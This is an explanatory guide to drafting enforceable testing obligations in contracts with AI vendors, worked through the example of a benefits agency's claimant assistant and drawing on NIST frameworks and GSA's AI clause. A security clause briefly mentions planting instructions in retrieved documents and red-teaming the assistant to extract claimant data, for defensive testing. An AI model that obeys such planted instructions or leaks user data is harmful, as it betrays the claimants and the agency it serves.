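# Testing and evaluation obligations in contracts with AI vendors

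## What a testing obligation is and which frameworks it draws on

A testing obligation is a contract term that requires one of the parties to check how a system performs and attaches a consequence to the result. In AI contracts, these terms specify who runs the test, what material it uses, how often it is run, what score is good enough, and what the vendor owes the buyer if the system falls short. Buyers often borrow the wording from risk-management frameworks, which are published and usually voluntary sets of outcomes or processes for handling the risks of AI. In the United States, a common source is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. The law firm Goodwin, in *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026), calls NIST a "non-regulatory" agency, meaning that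 it publishes standards and guidance but does not enforce them.

NIST wrote the framework for organisations that want to manage their own risks. Much of the difficulty in using its language in a contract arises because the two parties have different interests.

### A benefits agency buys an assistant

Suppose a public benefits agency wants an assistant on its website to answer claimants' questions, such as whether a week of temporary work affects a payment, which papers prove a tenancy, or how long someone has to appeal. It signs a contract with a vendor, the company that will supply and run the assistant. The vendor rents access to a language model (the program that generates the text) from an upstream provider. When a claimant types a question, the vendor's software looks up passages in the agency's rulebook and sends them to the provider's model along with the question and some standing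 instructions. The claimant sees the text that comes back. The agency has a contract with the vendor, and the vendor has one with the provider, but the agency and the provider have no contract with each other.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agency | The answers on its own website, complaints, its own rulebook; conversation logs only if the vendor gives access | The rulebook, the pages on which the assistant appears, whether to keep it switched on |
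| Vendor | Its own instructions and search step, the questions and answers; about the model, whatever the provider discloses | The instructions, the search step, the filters, which model to rent |
| Upstream provider | Its model, training data and test results; the requests that reach its servers, within its data terms | The model, its built-in safeguards, the date on which a version retires |

Claimants, who bear the cost of a wrong answer, see one answer each and can change nothing.

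*AI Lifecycle Transfer of Governance & Risk Control from Seller to Buyer*, a public comment submitted to NIST while it was drafting the AI RMF, describes how control passes from a single seller to a single buyer. The seller has full control over testing during development and over later updates. The buyer may ask for disclosure but has "limited ability to validate responses", though it may hire an outside auditor to try. At deployment, control passes to the buyer, who becomes responsible for monitoring, the data users enter and how people use the system. A seller that wants access or limits after that must negotiate for them. The comment places procurement and contracting at this point of transfer and criticizes the draft framework for mentioning procurement only once.

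Two entries on that map do not fit the agency's purchase. The comment gives the buyer full control over monitoring, which is accurate when the buyer runs the software on its own machines. Here the vendor hosts the assistant and holds the logs, so the agency would be responsible for monitoring a system it cannot see. The comment also gives the seller full control over updates, but the vendor lacks that control because the model provider can change or retire the underlying model. If the vendor promises "no changes without notice", it is making a promise on behalf of the provider, which has not signed the agency's contract.

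NIST recognises part of this problem. Its framework lists third-party components among the things that make risk hard to measure, since the developer's metrics may not match those of the organisation that deploys the system, and the developer may not be open about which metrics it used. For example, the provider may publish scores on general tests of reasoning or coding, but the agency wants to know how many claimants are told the right appeal deadline, which can't be calculated from those scores. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying. (Federal agencies now write "SI" for AI, for reasons explained below.) Until those responsibilities are clarified, the agency has to assign them in its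 own contract.

### Why uptime and bug fixes are not enough

Software contracts typically commit the vendor to a minimum uptime (the share of time the service responds) and to repairing defects. Both promises remain useful for an AI assistant, but neither covers whether its answers are right, which is what the agency cares about most.

A 99.9% uptime commitment allows about 43 minutes of outage in a 30-day month. An assistant can meet it while giving every claimant the wrong deadline, because uptime measures only whether the service is available.

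Defect clauses also fail, though less obviously, because they usually define a defect as a departure from the documentation that the vendor's engineers can reproduce. A language model ordinarily picks its words partly by chance, so the same question can get answers that differ in substance as well as wording. Suppose the assistant gets the appeal deadline wrong one time in twenty. A claimant complains, and an engineer asks the same question five times. The chance that all five answers are correct is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77%, and the engineer may well close the ticket as not reproducible. Meanwhile, if 2,000 claimants ask that question in a month, about 100 of them get a wrong deadline. The engineer has acted in good faith, and there may be no faulty line of code to find. To hold the vendor responsible, the agency needs a promise about the error rate, which has to be measured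 by testing the assistant on many questions.

The other problem is that ordinary terms tie retesting to a new release, but the assistant's answers can change without one. The provider may update the model and keep its name, or someone at the vendor may reword the standing instructions. The legislature may also change a payment rate, which would make a previously correct answer wrong even though no one has touched the system. NIST notes more generally that the data behind AI systems can change "sometimes significantly and unexpectedly", with effects that are hard to understand, and that laboratory measurements may differ from what happens in real use. So even a good test before launch shows the agency only how the assistant performed on that day.

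Vendors can fairly object to some of this, because nobody can promise that a language model will never give a wrong answer. A buyer who insists on such a guarantee will get either a refusal or a worthless promise. NIST likewise warns in its framework that trying to eliminate negative risk entirely can be counterproductive, because not all failures can be eliminated. This is a good argument against a clause that requires zero errors, but a much weaker one against a clause with a stated error rate and an agreed way of measuring it.

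### What TEVV means

NIST calls this kind of checking TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The four terms are worth separating because a system can pass one check and fail another, but people use them loosely and contracts often treat them as one.

Testing means running the assistant on chosen questions and recording what happens. Evaluation means judging those results: whether 94 correct answers out of 100 is good, and whether the six failures are harmless or serious. Verification means checking whether the system meets its specification. If the specification requires every answer to cite a rule, a reviewer can verify that by looking for the citation. Validation means checking whether the system works for its intended use. An assistant that cites the correct rule every time, but in language most claimants cannot follow, would pass verification but fail validation.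 A vendor would rather promise verification because it can read the specification in advance. Most of the agency's risk is in validation, which depends on claimants the vendor has never met.

The public comment on NIST's draft assigns one round of TEVV to the seller during development and another to the buyer at deployment, alongside integration, staff training and piloting. NIST considers it best practice to separate the people who build and use a model from those who verify and validate it. For the agency's purchase, that would mean the engineers who wrote the assistant's instructions could not also grade its answers.

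### The frameworks that buyers borrow from

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directed NIST to produce a risk management framework for AI, and NIST released the AI RMF on 26 January 2023. Its core has four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies, roles and culture, and applies across the other three. Map covers what the system is for, who it affects and what could go wrong. Measure covers test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), for which the organisation chooses metrics and methods, applies them and documents what it did. Manage covers deciding which risks to act on and how, which can mean taking a system out of use. NIST wants organisations to do all of this continuously over the system's life, which suits a product whose answers can change without a new release.

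The functions are divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, according to an unsigned online summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*. Each subcategory describes an outcome the organisation should reach and leaves the method open. A companion Playbook suggests actions for each outcome, but NIST describes it as "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety" and invites organisations to use as many or as few suggestions as they like. Some readers have hoped for firmer guidance. In *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, Winters and Fergusson (2023) went through Measure looking for "actionable instructions", while also describing the framework as voluntary.

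NIST says the AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Where no law or sector rule sets a limit, each organisation should define a reasonable one for itself. An agency that copies the Measure function into its contract therefore requires measurement without setting a pass mark. The agency has to decide what error rate is acceptable, such as one wrong deadline in twenty or one in a thousand, and write it down. NIST suggests starting by comparing a system that replaces or assists human work with some baseline. Here, the baseline could be the error rate of the agency's telephone staff, if the agency knows it.

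The Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), released on 26 July 2024, applies the same framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. Like the framework, it is voluntary. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page, the profile helps organisations identify the risks peculiar to generative AI and proposes actions for handling them. It covers twelve risks, and testing before deployment is one of its main themes. The risk the agency would recognise first is confabulation, NIST's word for false statements that a model presents with confidence, such as an invented deadline. Another, "value chain and component integration", concerns parts that come from upstream suppliers, such as the model the vendor rents.

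ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, reviews and records through which an organisation runs its AI work. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets its requirements, so an unsigned reference guide, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, lists it as the "certifiable complement" to NIST's text. The standard's controls include defining how the organisation verifies and validates its AI systems, and a process for dealing with suppliers. A company has to meet the standard only to get and keep the certificate. Because the certificate covers the organisation, it shows the agency that the vendor has a process for testing its products, but not how often this assistant gets the appeal deadline right. It would be a mistake to accept the certificate in place of a test result.

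### The draft successor

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0" for public comment and named it as the successor to the AI RMF 1.0. The diagram accompanying the notice still has Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. However, the change from 1.0 to 2.0 suggests a major revision, because NIST's 2023 versioning rule changes the first digit only for major revisions.

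Version 2.0 is still a draft and does not yet replace version 1.0, but it complicates contracts signed now. If the agency's contract refers to "the NIST AI RMF" without a version, the parties can later disagree about which text they meant. If it refers to the framework "as updated from time to time", the vendor takes on duties from a final text that neither side has read, and a careful vendor will object or raise its price. Naming version 1.0 and agreeing to discuss the new version when NIST finishes it avoids both problems, though it means another negotiation later.

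The "SI" in the title stands for "super intelligence" and does not indicate how capable a system is. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence" in their non-statutory documents. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?* (2026), explains that the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI and that nobody needs to rewrite existing contracts. Usage still varies. Giella, in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), found both terms on the websites of several departments and reports that California's governor has told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". A federal benefits agency and a Californian one could therefore buy the same assistant under different names. The two terms may also come to mean different things, since the order includes a request for proposals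 for a federal definition of super intelligence. A contract can avoid relying on either label by describing the system it covers or citing the statutory definition by section.

### How a voluntary text becomes binding

These documents bind the agency's vendor only if someone adopts them in a binding form. A legislature can write testing duties into a statute, as the European Union did in its AI Act, or require companies to follow a named framework. A government can use a procurement rule to put standard terms into its agencies' contracts; the US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, has drafted an AI clause of this type. The agency and the vendor can also sign a contract in which the vendor promises to carry out stated parts of a framework. The vendor then owes exactly what it promised, so a vendor that agrees to "take account of" the AI RMF has agreed to very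 little. Voluntary texts can also carry weight without being adopted. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026) suggests that another voluntary NIST document, a draft profile on AI and cybersecurity, could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs judging whether a company took enough care. Such a benchmark may help a claimant who sues after losing a payment, but it gives the agency no right to see test results before the assistant goes live.

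## Turning a framework outcome into an enforceable duty

A clause that reads only "The Vendor shall comply with the NIST AI RMF" is quick to write but hard to enforce. Suppose the benefits agency uses it, and three months after launch discovers that the assistant has been giving claimants the wrong appeal deadline. The agency's best argument for a breach is outcome MEASURE 2.5, under which a system should be "demonstrated to be valid and reliable". The vendor replies that it demonstrated this before launch, and produces a report of a test on 40 questions its own engineers wrote. The framework sets no minimum number of questions, no error rate and no rule about who writes the test, so the agency has no standard for judging the report.

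The vendor could also argue, probably more convincingly, that it used the framework as NIST intended even if it skipped MEASURE 2.5 altogether. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter that lists the outcomes, tells users to apply the functions "as best suits their needs" and accepts that some will select only some of the subcategories.

The agency also cannot argue that the vendor ignored the most important risk, because under NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) the organisation applying the framework decides which risks are highest. The agency and the vendor are both organisations, and the text does not specify whose priorities count.

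NIST writes its outcomes in the passive voice (systems "are monitored", results "are documented"), so they do not specify who must act. This suits a document for organisations of every size, since each can decide who does the work. In a contract, if a duty does not name the vendor, the agency cannot show that the vendor was the one who failed to perform it.

### The conversion procedure

To convert an outcome into a duty, the drafter answers seven questions about it.

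1. Who acts? The answer has to be a party to the contract, because the contract cannot bind anyone else.
2. On which system and configuration? For the assistant, this means the model version, standing instructions, search step, filters and edition of the rulebook. A test of the vendor's demonstration site shows little about the agency's website.
3. By what test? The clause names the questions, where they come from and who marks the answers.
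4. To what threshold? The parties agree a pass mark, meaning a score together with a rule for statistical uncertainty.
5. How often? "Regularly" becomes a date, an interval or an event, such as a change of model.
6. With what evidence? The agency needs the questions, answers and marks, since it cannot check a summary.
7. With what consequence for failure? Without one, the vendor can fail the test, report the failure and carry on.

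The agency has to supply some of the answers. MEASURE 2.4 and MEASURE 2.7 apply to components and risks "as identified in the map function", so they have little content until someone has done the mapping. The agency can attach a short schedule listing the assistant's topics, users and components, and the errors that would do most harm. A wrong appeal deadline would rank high among those errors, because a claimant who misses the deadline may lose the right to appeal.

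NIST guidance can help answer the third and fourth questions. *Measure*, part of NIST's Playbook, suggests defining acceptable limits for performance and deciding in advance how to correct a system that falls outside them. It also suggests that organisations document how much drift from baseline performance is acceptable, but gives no figure. NIST has also published a draft framework for designing the test, the TEVV-Athlon Framework. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for building customised assessments from an organisation's objectives. The agency could use such a method to write its test schedule, but the vendor's duty would still be to pass the resulting test.

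In the three clauses below, "the Assistant" means the service that claimants use on the agency's website, in the configuration recorded in Schedule 1. The numbers are placeholders, since a real threshold depends on the sample size and on how serious a mistake would be.

### MEASURE 2.4: monitoring in production

The outcome is that the "functionality and behavior of the AI system and its components" are "monitored when in production". A vendor with a dashboard of response times could argue that it meets this outcome. NIST elsewhere separates functionality monitoring, which checks whether a system still works as intended, from operational monitoring, which checks whether its infrastructure delivers consistent service. The dashboard covers only the infrastructure. Promising "industry-standard monitoring" would not help much. Kahra, Steed and colleagues (2026), in a NIST report on monitoring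 deployed systems, describe best practices and validated methods as nascent, so the clause has to set out its own method.

> (a) Each Monday the Vendor shall draw at random, from the previous week's conversations with the Assistant, 100 conversations on any topic and another 100 about appeal deadlines, or all of them if there are fewer. It shall remove names and claim numbers and send both samples to the Agency, with the rulebook passages that the Assistant retrieved.
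>
> (b) Within five working days the Agency shall mark each answer right or wrong under the guide in Schedule 2.
>
> (c) If the Agency marks more than eight answers wrong in either sample, the Vendor shall find the cause and report it in writing, with the supporting logs, within ten working days.
>
> (d) If the Agency marks more than fifteen answers wrong in either sample, the Vendor shall also, within four hours of notice, replace the Assistant's answers on the affected topics with the Agency's telephone number until the Assistant passes the test in Schedule 3.
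>
> (e) These duties apply whether or not anyone has changed the Assistant. If the Vendor misses a deadline in this clause, the remedies in Clause 20 apply.

The second sample is needed because a general one would miss the error the agency fears most. If one conversation in fifty is about appeal deadlines, a random 100 will contain about two. The agency marks the answers itself because its staff know the rules and the vendor has an interest in the score. At three minutes an answer, marking 200 answers a week takes ten hours. A smaller agency might sample monthly and accept finding problems later.

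Under paragraphs (c) and (d), a bad score triggers a duty to act but is not itself a breach. The schedule can then set out the methods for telling a real change in output from chance. Paragraph (d) also covers a problem that an uptime clause misses. Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)* notes that AI monitoring terms can oblige a vendor to pause or retrain a model even while the system is technically "available".

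### MEASURE 1.3: independent assessors

NIST wants regular assessments to involve in-house experts from outside the core development team "and/or independent assessors". The "and/or" lets a vendor meet this outcome with a colleague from another team, who may be competent but shares the developers' employer and launch date. NIST also recommends consulting outside experts, users and affected communities, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", which a vendor would naturally read as its own.

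NIST's Playbook is more demanding. It suggests checking whether assessors have the independence and resources they need, and what incentives the testing process gives people to find risks. The clause below turns those suggestions into conditions on who the assessor is, what they can see and who reads the report first.

> (a) Before launch, and once every twelve months afterwards, the Agency may appoint an Assessor to test the Assistant against the pass marks in Schedule 3.
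>
> (b) The Assessor must never have worked on the Assistant, and must have earned less than 5% of its revenue over the past two years from the Vendor and the Upstream Provider together. The Vendor may reject one candidate a year on the ground that the candidate competes with it.
>
> (c) Within ten working days of the Agency's request, the Vendor shall give the Assessor a working copy of the Assistant, its standing instructions and its test records. The Vendor may require the Assessor to keep these confidential but may not restrict what the Assessor reports to the Agency.
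>
> (d) The Agency shall send the Vendor a copy of the report. The Vendor may attach comments but may not require changes.
>
> (e) The Agency shall pay for one assessment a year, and the Vendor shall pay for each repeat after a failure. The Vendor shall not launch the Assistant until the Assessor reports a pass. If the Assistant fails a later assessment, paragraph (d) of the monitoring clause applies to the topics it failed.

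The assessor does not sign this contract and owes nothing under it, so the agency needs a separate appointment letter that commits the assessor to a method, a deadline and confidentiality. Vendors reasonably worry about paragraph (c), because the standing instructions may be the most valuable thing they have written. If the vendor will not hand them over, the parties can let the assessor read them on the vendor's premises, which protects the text and still lets the assessor see why an answer went wrong.

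### MEASURE 2.7: security and resilience

Under this outcome, "AI system security and resilience" are "evaluated and documented". A vendor could find that any claimant can extract another claimant's conversation, document the finding and satisfy the outcome without repairing the flaw. So the clause has to add a threshold and a duty to repair.

It also has to test both security and resilience. NIST describes resilience as the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event, while security also includes preventing attacks and protecting against them. For the assistant, a security failure might start with someone planting an instruction in a document that the search step reads. If the search step goes down, the assistant might keep answering from what the model learned about benefits law in training, which would be a resilience failure.

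The Playbook recommends red-teaming, which means deliberately trying, under agreed rules, to make a system fail or misbehave. It suggests metrics such as how long an attacker takes to get past a safeguard. The clause leaves the rules of engagement and the attempt budget (the number of tries, hours or queries the red team may use) to a schedule.

> (a) The Agency may have a red team attack a copy of the Assistant before launch, every six months afterwards, and within 30 days of any change to the model or standing instructions. The rules and the limit on attempts are in Schedule 4.
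>
> (b) The Assistant fails if the red team obtains any real or simulated claimant's data, or if the number of attempts that make the Assistant misstate a claimant's rights exceeds the threshold in Schedule 4.
>
> (c) During the exercise the Vendor shall disconnect the model and the search step in turn. The Assistant fails if it gives any answer about benefits more than 60 seconds after either disconnection, or if the Vendor needs more than four hours to restore the configuration in Schedule 1.
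>
> (d) The Vendor shall log every attempt, including unsuccessful ones, and give the log to the Agency within five working days.
>
> (e) After a failure the Vendor shall switch off the affected function, repair it within 20 working days, and let the red team repeat the successful attacks and try variations of them.

Under paragraph (b), the vendor promises that a known team making a known number of attempts will not extract any personal data. This is narrower than a guarantee of zero errors, which vendors rightly refuse, because it does not cover every attacker. The vendor may still want a high price for this promise, and the agency should expect to pay more if the test allows more attempts.

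The parties could describe the attacks in scope by drawing on a draft taxonomy that NIST (2026) released on 9 November, whose index lets them cite individual attacks. The taxonomy concentrates on agentic systems, which take actions as well as produce text, so some entries will not apply to an assistant that only answers questions.

### Five more outcomes in brief

The same seven questions work for outcomes that need less drafting. The wording quoted here matches version 1.0 of the framework. In the table, a "held-out test set" is a set of cases the vendor has not seen and cannot tune the system to.

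| NIST outcome | Duty for the benefits assistant | Evidence and consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GOVERN 6.1: policies "that address AI risks associated with third-party entities" | Before signing, and 30 days before any change it controls, the vendor lists every upstream supplier, the data each receives and any known infringement claim. The list must cover every supplier that handles a claimant's question. | The list and the relevant supplier terms. The agency may refuse a new supplier. |
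| MEASURE 2.3: performance "demonstrated for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)" | Before launch, the agency runs a held-out test set of real claimants' questions on the configuration in Schedule 1. The assistant must reach the pass mark. | All questions, answers and marks, plus a list of differences between the test and live settings. The agency does not accept or pay until the assistant passes. |
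| MEASURE 2.5: system "demonstrated to be valid and reliable" | Before launch and each year, the vendor asks 100 agreed questions ten times each, and the agency checks whether a panel of claimants can act correctly on the answers. Schedule 3 sets a pass mark for each check. | Transcripts, panel results and a list of untested topics and languages. Failed and untested topics stay switched off. |
| MANAGE 3.1: risks "from third-party resources are regularly monitored" | Each week the vendor reruns a fixed set of questions on the rented model and compares the marks with the baseline, meaning the recorded results of the accepted system. Schedule 3 sets the permitted fall. | Dated results, sent to the agency within one working day of an excessive fall. The vendor restores the earlier version if it can, or switches off the affected topics. |
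| MANAGE 4.1: "Post-deployment AI system monitoring plans are implemented" | The vendor provides a button for reporting wrong answers and passes each report to the agency within one working day. It rehearses a full shutdown twice a year and must finish within an hour. | A monthly log of reports and the record of each rehearsal. If the vendor misses either deadline, it submits a correction plan and repeats the rehearsal. |

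MANAGE 4.1 covers much more than the table row, including appeals, recovery and change management. An agency that wants all of it should write several clauses.

### Promising a result or promising a process

The vendor can promise that the assistant will reach a score, or promise to carry out certain work, such as testing. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) lists vendor warranties in both forms, joined by "and/or". For training data, the vendor can warrant that the data has no errors or gaps, or that it checks for errors and corrects any it finds. A drafter who copies the "and/or" into a contract lets the vendor argue that testing alone is enough.

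A promised result is easier for the agency to enforce because it only has to show the score, without investigating how the vendor's engineers work. The vendor can reach that score however it likes. Under a process promise, the vendor can sample and report on time and attend every meeting while the answers get worse, and the agency cannot claim a breach.

Vendors nonetheless have a serious case for process duties, because they don't control the buyer's prompts, data or users. If the agency forgets to replace a page of its rulebook after the legislature changes the appeal period, the assistant can quote the old page accurately and still give the wrong deadline. Or the agency might link to the assistant from its housing pages, leading thousands of people to ask about a subject nobody tested. NIST acknowledges that developers often lack information about how others will use a system, and that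 the way customers build it into their own services can complicate risk measurement. Morgan Lewis reports that vendors may prefer to divide regulatory compliance duties according to who controls the training data, the deployment environment or the end use, and the same reasoning applies to accuracy.

This argument is strongest against a promise about every live answer. It is much weaker against a promise about a fixed test, in which the agency supplies a dated edition of the rulebook, the questions cover agreed topics and the configuration is on record. The vendor then controls nearly everything that can vary except the upstream model, which it chose. A sensible contract would have the vendor promise a result on the acceptance test and each later retest, and take on process duties for live use. If the vendor blames the agency's data for a failure, it should have to show this from the logs,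 since it holds them.

National Law Review expects some vendors to reject indemnities (promises to cover the customer's losses) for inaccurate outputs. It suggests using that refusal to start a discussion of duties to detect inaccuracy or provide human review.

### What effort qualifiers do

A vendor that doesn't want to promise a result will often offer to "use reasonable efforts" to achieve it. This effort qualifier changes what the agency has to prove. If the vendor promises an error rate below 2% and a valid test shows 4%, the vendor is in breach. If it promises only reasonable efforts to stay below 2%, the same test shows only that it missed the target. The agency then has to show that the vendor did less than a reasonable vendor would have, mostly from records in the vendor's possession.

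English contracts usually say "endeavours", and English courts give some weight to the adjective before it. In *Rhodia v Huntsman* (2007), the High Court thought that reasonable endeavours probably require a party to take one reasonable course, while best endeavours probably require it to take all the reasonable courses it can. A party may also have to lose money to meet a best endeavours duty. In *Jet2.com v Blackpool Airport* (2012), the Court of Appeal held that an airport had breached such a duty by refusing flights outside normal hours, even though it lost money handling them. How far a party may protect its own finances depends on the contract.

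In the United States, the answer varies by state, and adjectives such as "reasonable" and "best" are less dependable. In *Williams v. Energy Transfer* (2017), the Delaware Supreme Court treated "commercially reasonable efforts" and "reasonable best efforts" alike, as duties to take all reasonable steps. In *Bloor v. Falstaff* (1979), a federal appeals court applying New York law held that a brewer that had promised its best efforts to sell a brand did not have to bankrupt itself, but could not neglect the brand's sales just to improve its own profits. Another federal court in New York refused to enforce a promise to use best efforts to agree a contract extension in *Pinnacle Books v. Harlequin* (1981), because the parties had given no standard for judging the efforts.

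It is risky to negotiate over "best" or "reasonable" efforts and leave the work undefined. The parties can list the minimum steps instead: "Reasonable efforts include at least asking the Upstream Provider for notice of changes in writing each quarter and subscribing to its change bulletins." A qualifier is fair here because the duty depends on a company that has not signed the contract. But drawing a sample every Monday is entirely within the vendor's power, so qualifying that duty only gives the vendor an excuse not to do it.

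### Citing the framework or copying out the duty

A contract can incorporate a framework by reference, which makes the outside text part of the agreement without reprinting it. This keeps the contract short, uses wording both sides can look up, and helps an agency that must show its auditors that it has adopted NIST's AI RMF. The drafter has to be explicit, because saying that the vendor's work is "informed by" the framework may not incorporate any of it.

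Explicit incorporation also has a drawback. If the contract incorporates the whole framework, it includes the statements that the framework is voluntary and that its actions are not a checklist, and the vendor can rely on them. Writing out the duty in the contract, as in the three clauses above, avoids this problem and specifies which "organization" must act, but it takes longer, and a drafter may leave something out. The agency can preserve the link to the framework for its auditors by adding: "This clause implements MEASURE 2.4 of the AI RMF 1.0. Nothing in that document reduces the Vendor's duties under this clause."

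A contract that cites the framework should fix the version, both because the draft 2.0 is uncertain and because revisions do not always follow from advances in testing. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 tasked NIST with removing references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, according to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). Version 1.0 has an outcome on diverse teams (GOVERN 3.1) and one on environmental impact (MEASURE 2.12). A buyer that relies on either would do better to copy it into the contract than to cite a text that NIST may rewrite. The notice also warns that the web pages may change, so the buyer should attach a saved copy instead of a link.

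Following framework updates makes more sense for security, where a list of attacks from 2026 may be badly out of date by 2028. The contract can fix the number of attempts allowed and the threshold, but let the red team add newly published attacks. For everything else, the parties can agree that the vendor will send a comparison of the old and new versions within 60 days of an update, and that the old text binds them until both sign an amendment.

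### Ranking the testing schedule above the vendor's terms

A vendor can use its standard terms to defeat the testing schedule if the order form ranks those terms first. The terms may provide the service "as is", disclaim accuracy, let the vendor change features at any time, and forbid customers to probe the system's security. For an off-the-shelf purchase, Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* recommends a gap analysis of how far the vendor's standard licence terms meet the buyer's requirements. The agency can compare the licence with the testing schedule before it negotiates, and then add an order-of-precedence clause that ranks the schedule first.

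> If this Testing Schedule conflicts with the Vendor's standard terms, including terms that the Vendor publishes online or that a user must click to accept, this Testing Schedule prevails. No disclaimer in those terms reduces a pass mark or a duty to repair. A test that follows this Testing Schedule is not a misuse of the service.

The second sentence is needed because a ranking applies only where two terms conflict. A court may try to read the terms together, and could conclude that the agency has a right to run the test but, because of the "as is" disclaimer, no claim when the assistant fails. The third sentence prevents the vendor from suspending the red team's account partway through the test. A vendor that sells one service to hundreds of customers will resist giving one customer's schedule priority over all of its standard terms. The clause can meet that objection by leaving unrelated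 matters, such as payment and ownership, under those terms.

The agency's contract with the vendor does not bind the upstream provider. If the provider's terms prohibit adversarial testing, the provider can cut off the vendor's access during a test that the contract expressly permits. The contract should therefore require the vendor to obtain the provider's written permission before the first test and show it to the agency.

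## What published government and model clauses require

A vendor can dispute one agency's testing schedule more easily than a single clause that a government writes for all its agencies. The US General Services Administration (GSA) now has such a clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, for the contracts from which other federal agencies order. It took effect on 19 October 2026. "GSAR" refers to GSA's own acquisition regulation, which GSA has not yet amended to include the clause. GSA adopted it through a memorandum, RGO-2026-01, as a "class deviation", an authorised departure from the existing rules for a whole class of contracts.

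*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that the deviation applies as policy until GSA rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking, which will include another comment period. Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts. Because the text may change again, a contract should include the version it uses as an attachment.

The clause covers purchases of chatbots, agents and similar tools in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It would apply to a federal version of the benefits assistant, but generally not to a consultant's private use of a chatbot to draft a report. The law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the clause overrides conflicting vendor terms, including those a user accepts by clicking. A single buyer has to negotiate that precedence for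 itself.

### What the agency may test

Under the clause, the agency may run its own automated benchmarks, sets of questions that a program submits and scores, to check for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". No effort qualifier limits this right. Zava (2026) writes in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the right applies to the system as deployed and configured for the government's users. For the assistant, that includes the vendor's instructions and search step as well as the rented model. A benchmark of the whole system would catch an answer taken from an outdated rulebook page, which a test of the model alone would miss.

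To submit thousands of questions, the agency needs an interface that a program can use, but the vendor need only make "best efforts" to provide the tools and interfaces. If the vendor has none and would need months to build them, the agency can exercise its right only by having staff type the questions. At two minutes each, 2,000 questions would take about 67 hours. Zava recommends trying the testing route during the pilot, before the buyer depends on it.

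The testing terms also set no pass mark. If a benchmark shows that the assistant gets 6% of appeal deadlines wrong, that figure does not by itself prove a breach, because the vendor's duty is to use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritise accuracy. The agency has a slightly better argument if the assistant confidently stated a wrong deadline when its sources conflicted. Under the same sentence of the clause, the vendor "must acknowledge uncertainty" where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and the "reasonable efforts" qualifier arguably does not apply to that duty.

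Of the seven drafting questions, GSA has settled who acts and which system counts. It lets the agency choose the test, and the agency must still set the threshold in its own order.

### Notice of changes and time to test them

The vendor must notify the agency within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that materially increases output bias, weakens guardrails or degrades performance or truthfulness. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and any negative effects it found. This duty is not limited to reasonable or best efforts, but the vendor decides whether a change is material, and the seven days start only when it identifies the change.

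For example, the upstream provider might change the model on 1 March, and the vendor might notice on 20 March that answers have worsened. The notice would be due by 27 March. If 2,000 claimants a month ask about appeal deadlines, more than 1,700 will have asked by then. A vendor that never measures accuracy may not notice the decline at all. The notice duty therefore works best with a duty to sample answers regularly, which the agency has to add.

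When a vendor intends to discontinue or replace a model, another term requires it to use "reasonable efforts" to give the agency access to the successor while the old model still runs, for at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. This evaluation window lets the agency test the replacement before it has to switch. Because the term requires only reasonable efforts, a vendor that makes them but provides only ten days has arguably complied. The March 2026 draft used the same numbers and did not define "major" or "minor", so a company could halve the window by numbering a major release as a minor one.

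The protection is weaker still when a third party controls the retirement, as it would for the benefits assistant. The vendor must then pass on the provider's notice within five business days and make "best efforts" to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. In a recent example from Zava, Anthropic gave developers notice on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one of its Claude models on 30 November. A vendor that took the full five business days would have told its customer on 7 October, 54 days before the retirement. That is enough time for a 30-day window if the successor is already available, but three weeks' notice from the provider would be too short.

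### Documents, suspension and costs

The agency can also request documentation. The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) listed testing methods, known biases, limitations and performance metrics among the items a vendor might have to supply. But it covered only "existing commercial documentation or disclosures", a phrase the June draft kept. A vendor that had never measured the error rate on appeal deadlines would have had no record to supply and no duty under that paragraph to create one.

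For systems that work through intermediate steps, the final clause requires the vendor to give the agency a summary of the recorded actions, the choice of model and the sources retrieved for individual answers. This summary could show whether a wrong deadline came from the rulebook or from the model. The duty covers only functions that the system performs and records. If a required capability does not exist when the agency awards the contract, the vendor may make best efforts to develop it and provide an interim means until it is ready.

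If the model performs poorly on a benchmark, the agency can suspend its use "at any time". This part of the clause has no effort qualifier and does not require the agency to prove a breach first. Suspension may be the most useful remedy for claimants because it stops the wrong answers, but it does not compensate anyone who has already missed an appeal. The agency should specify in its order whether it will keep paying during a suspension.

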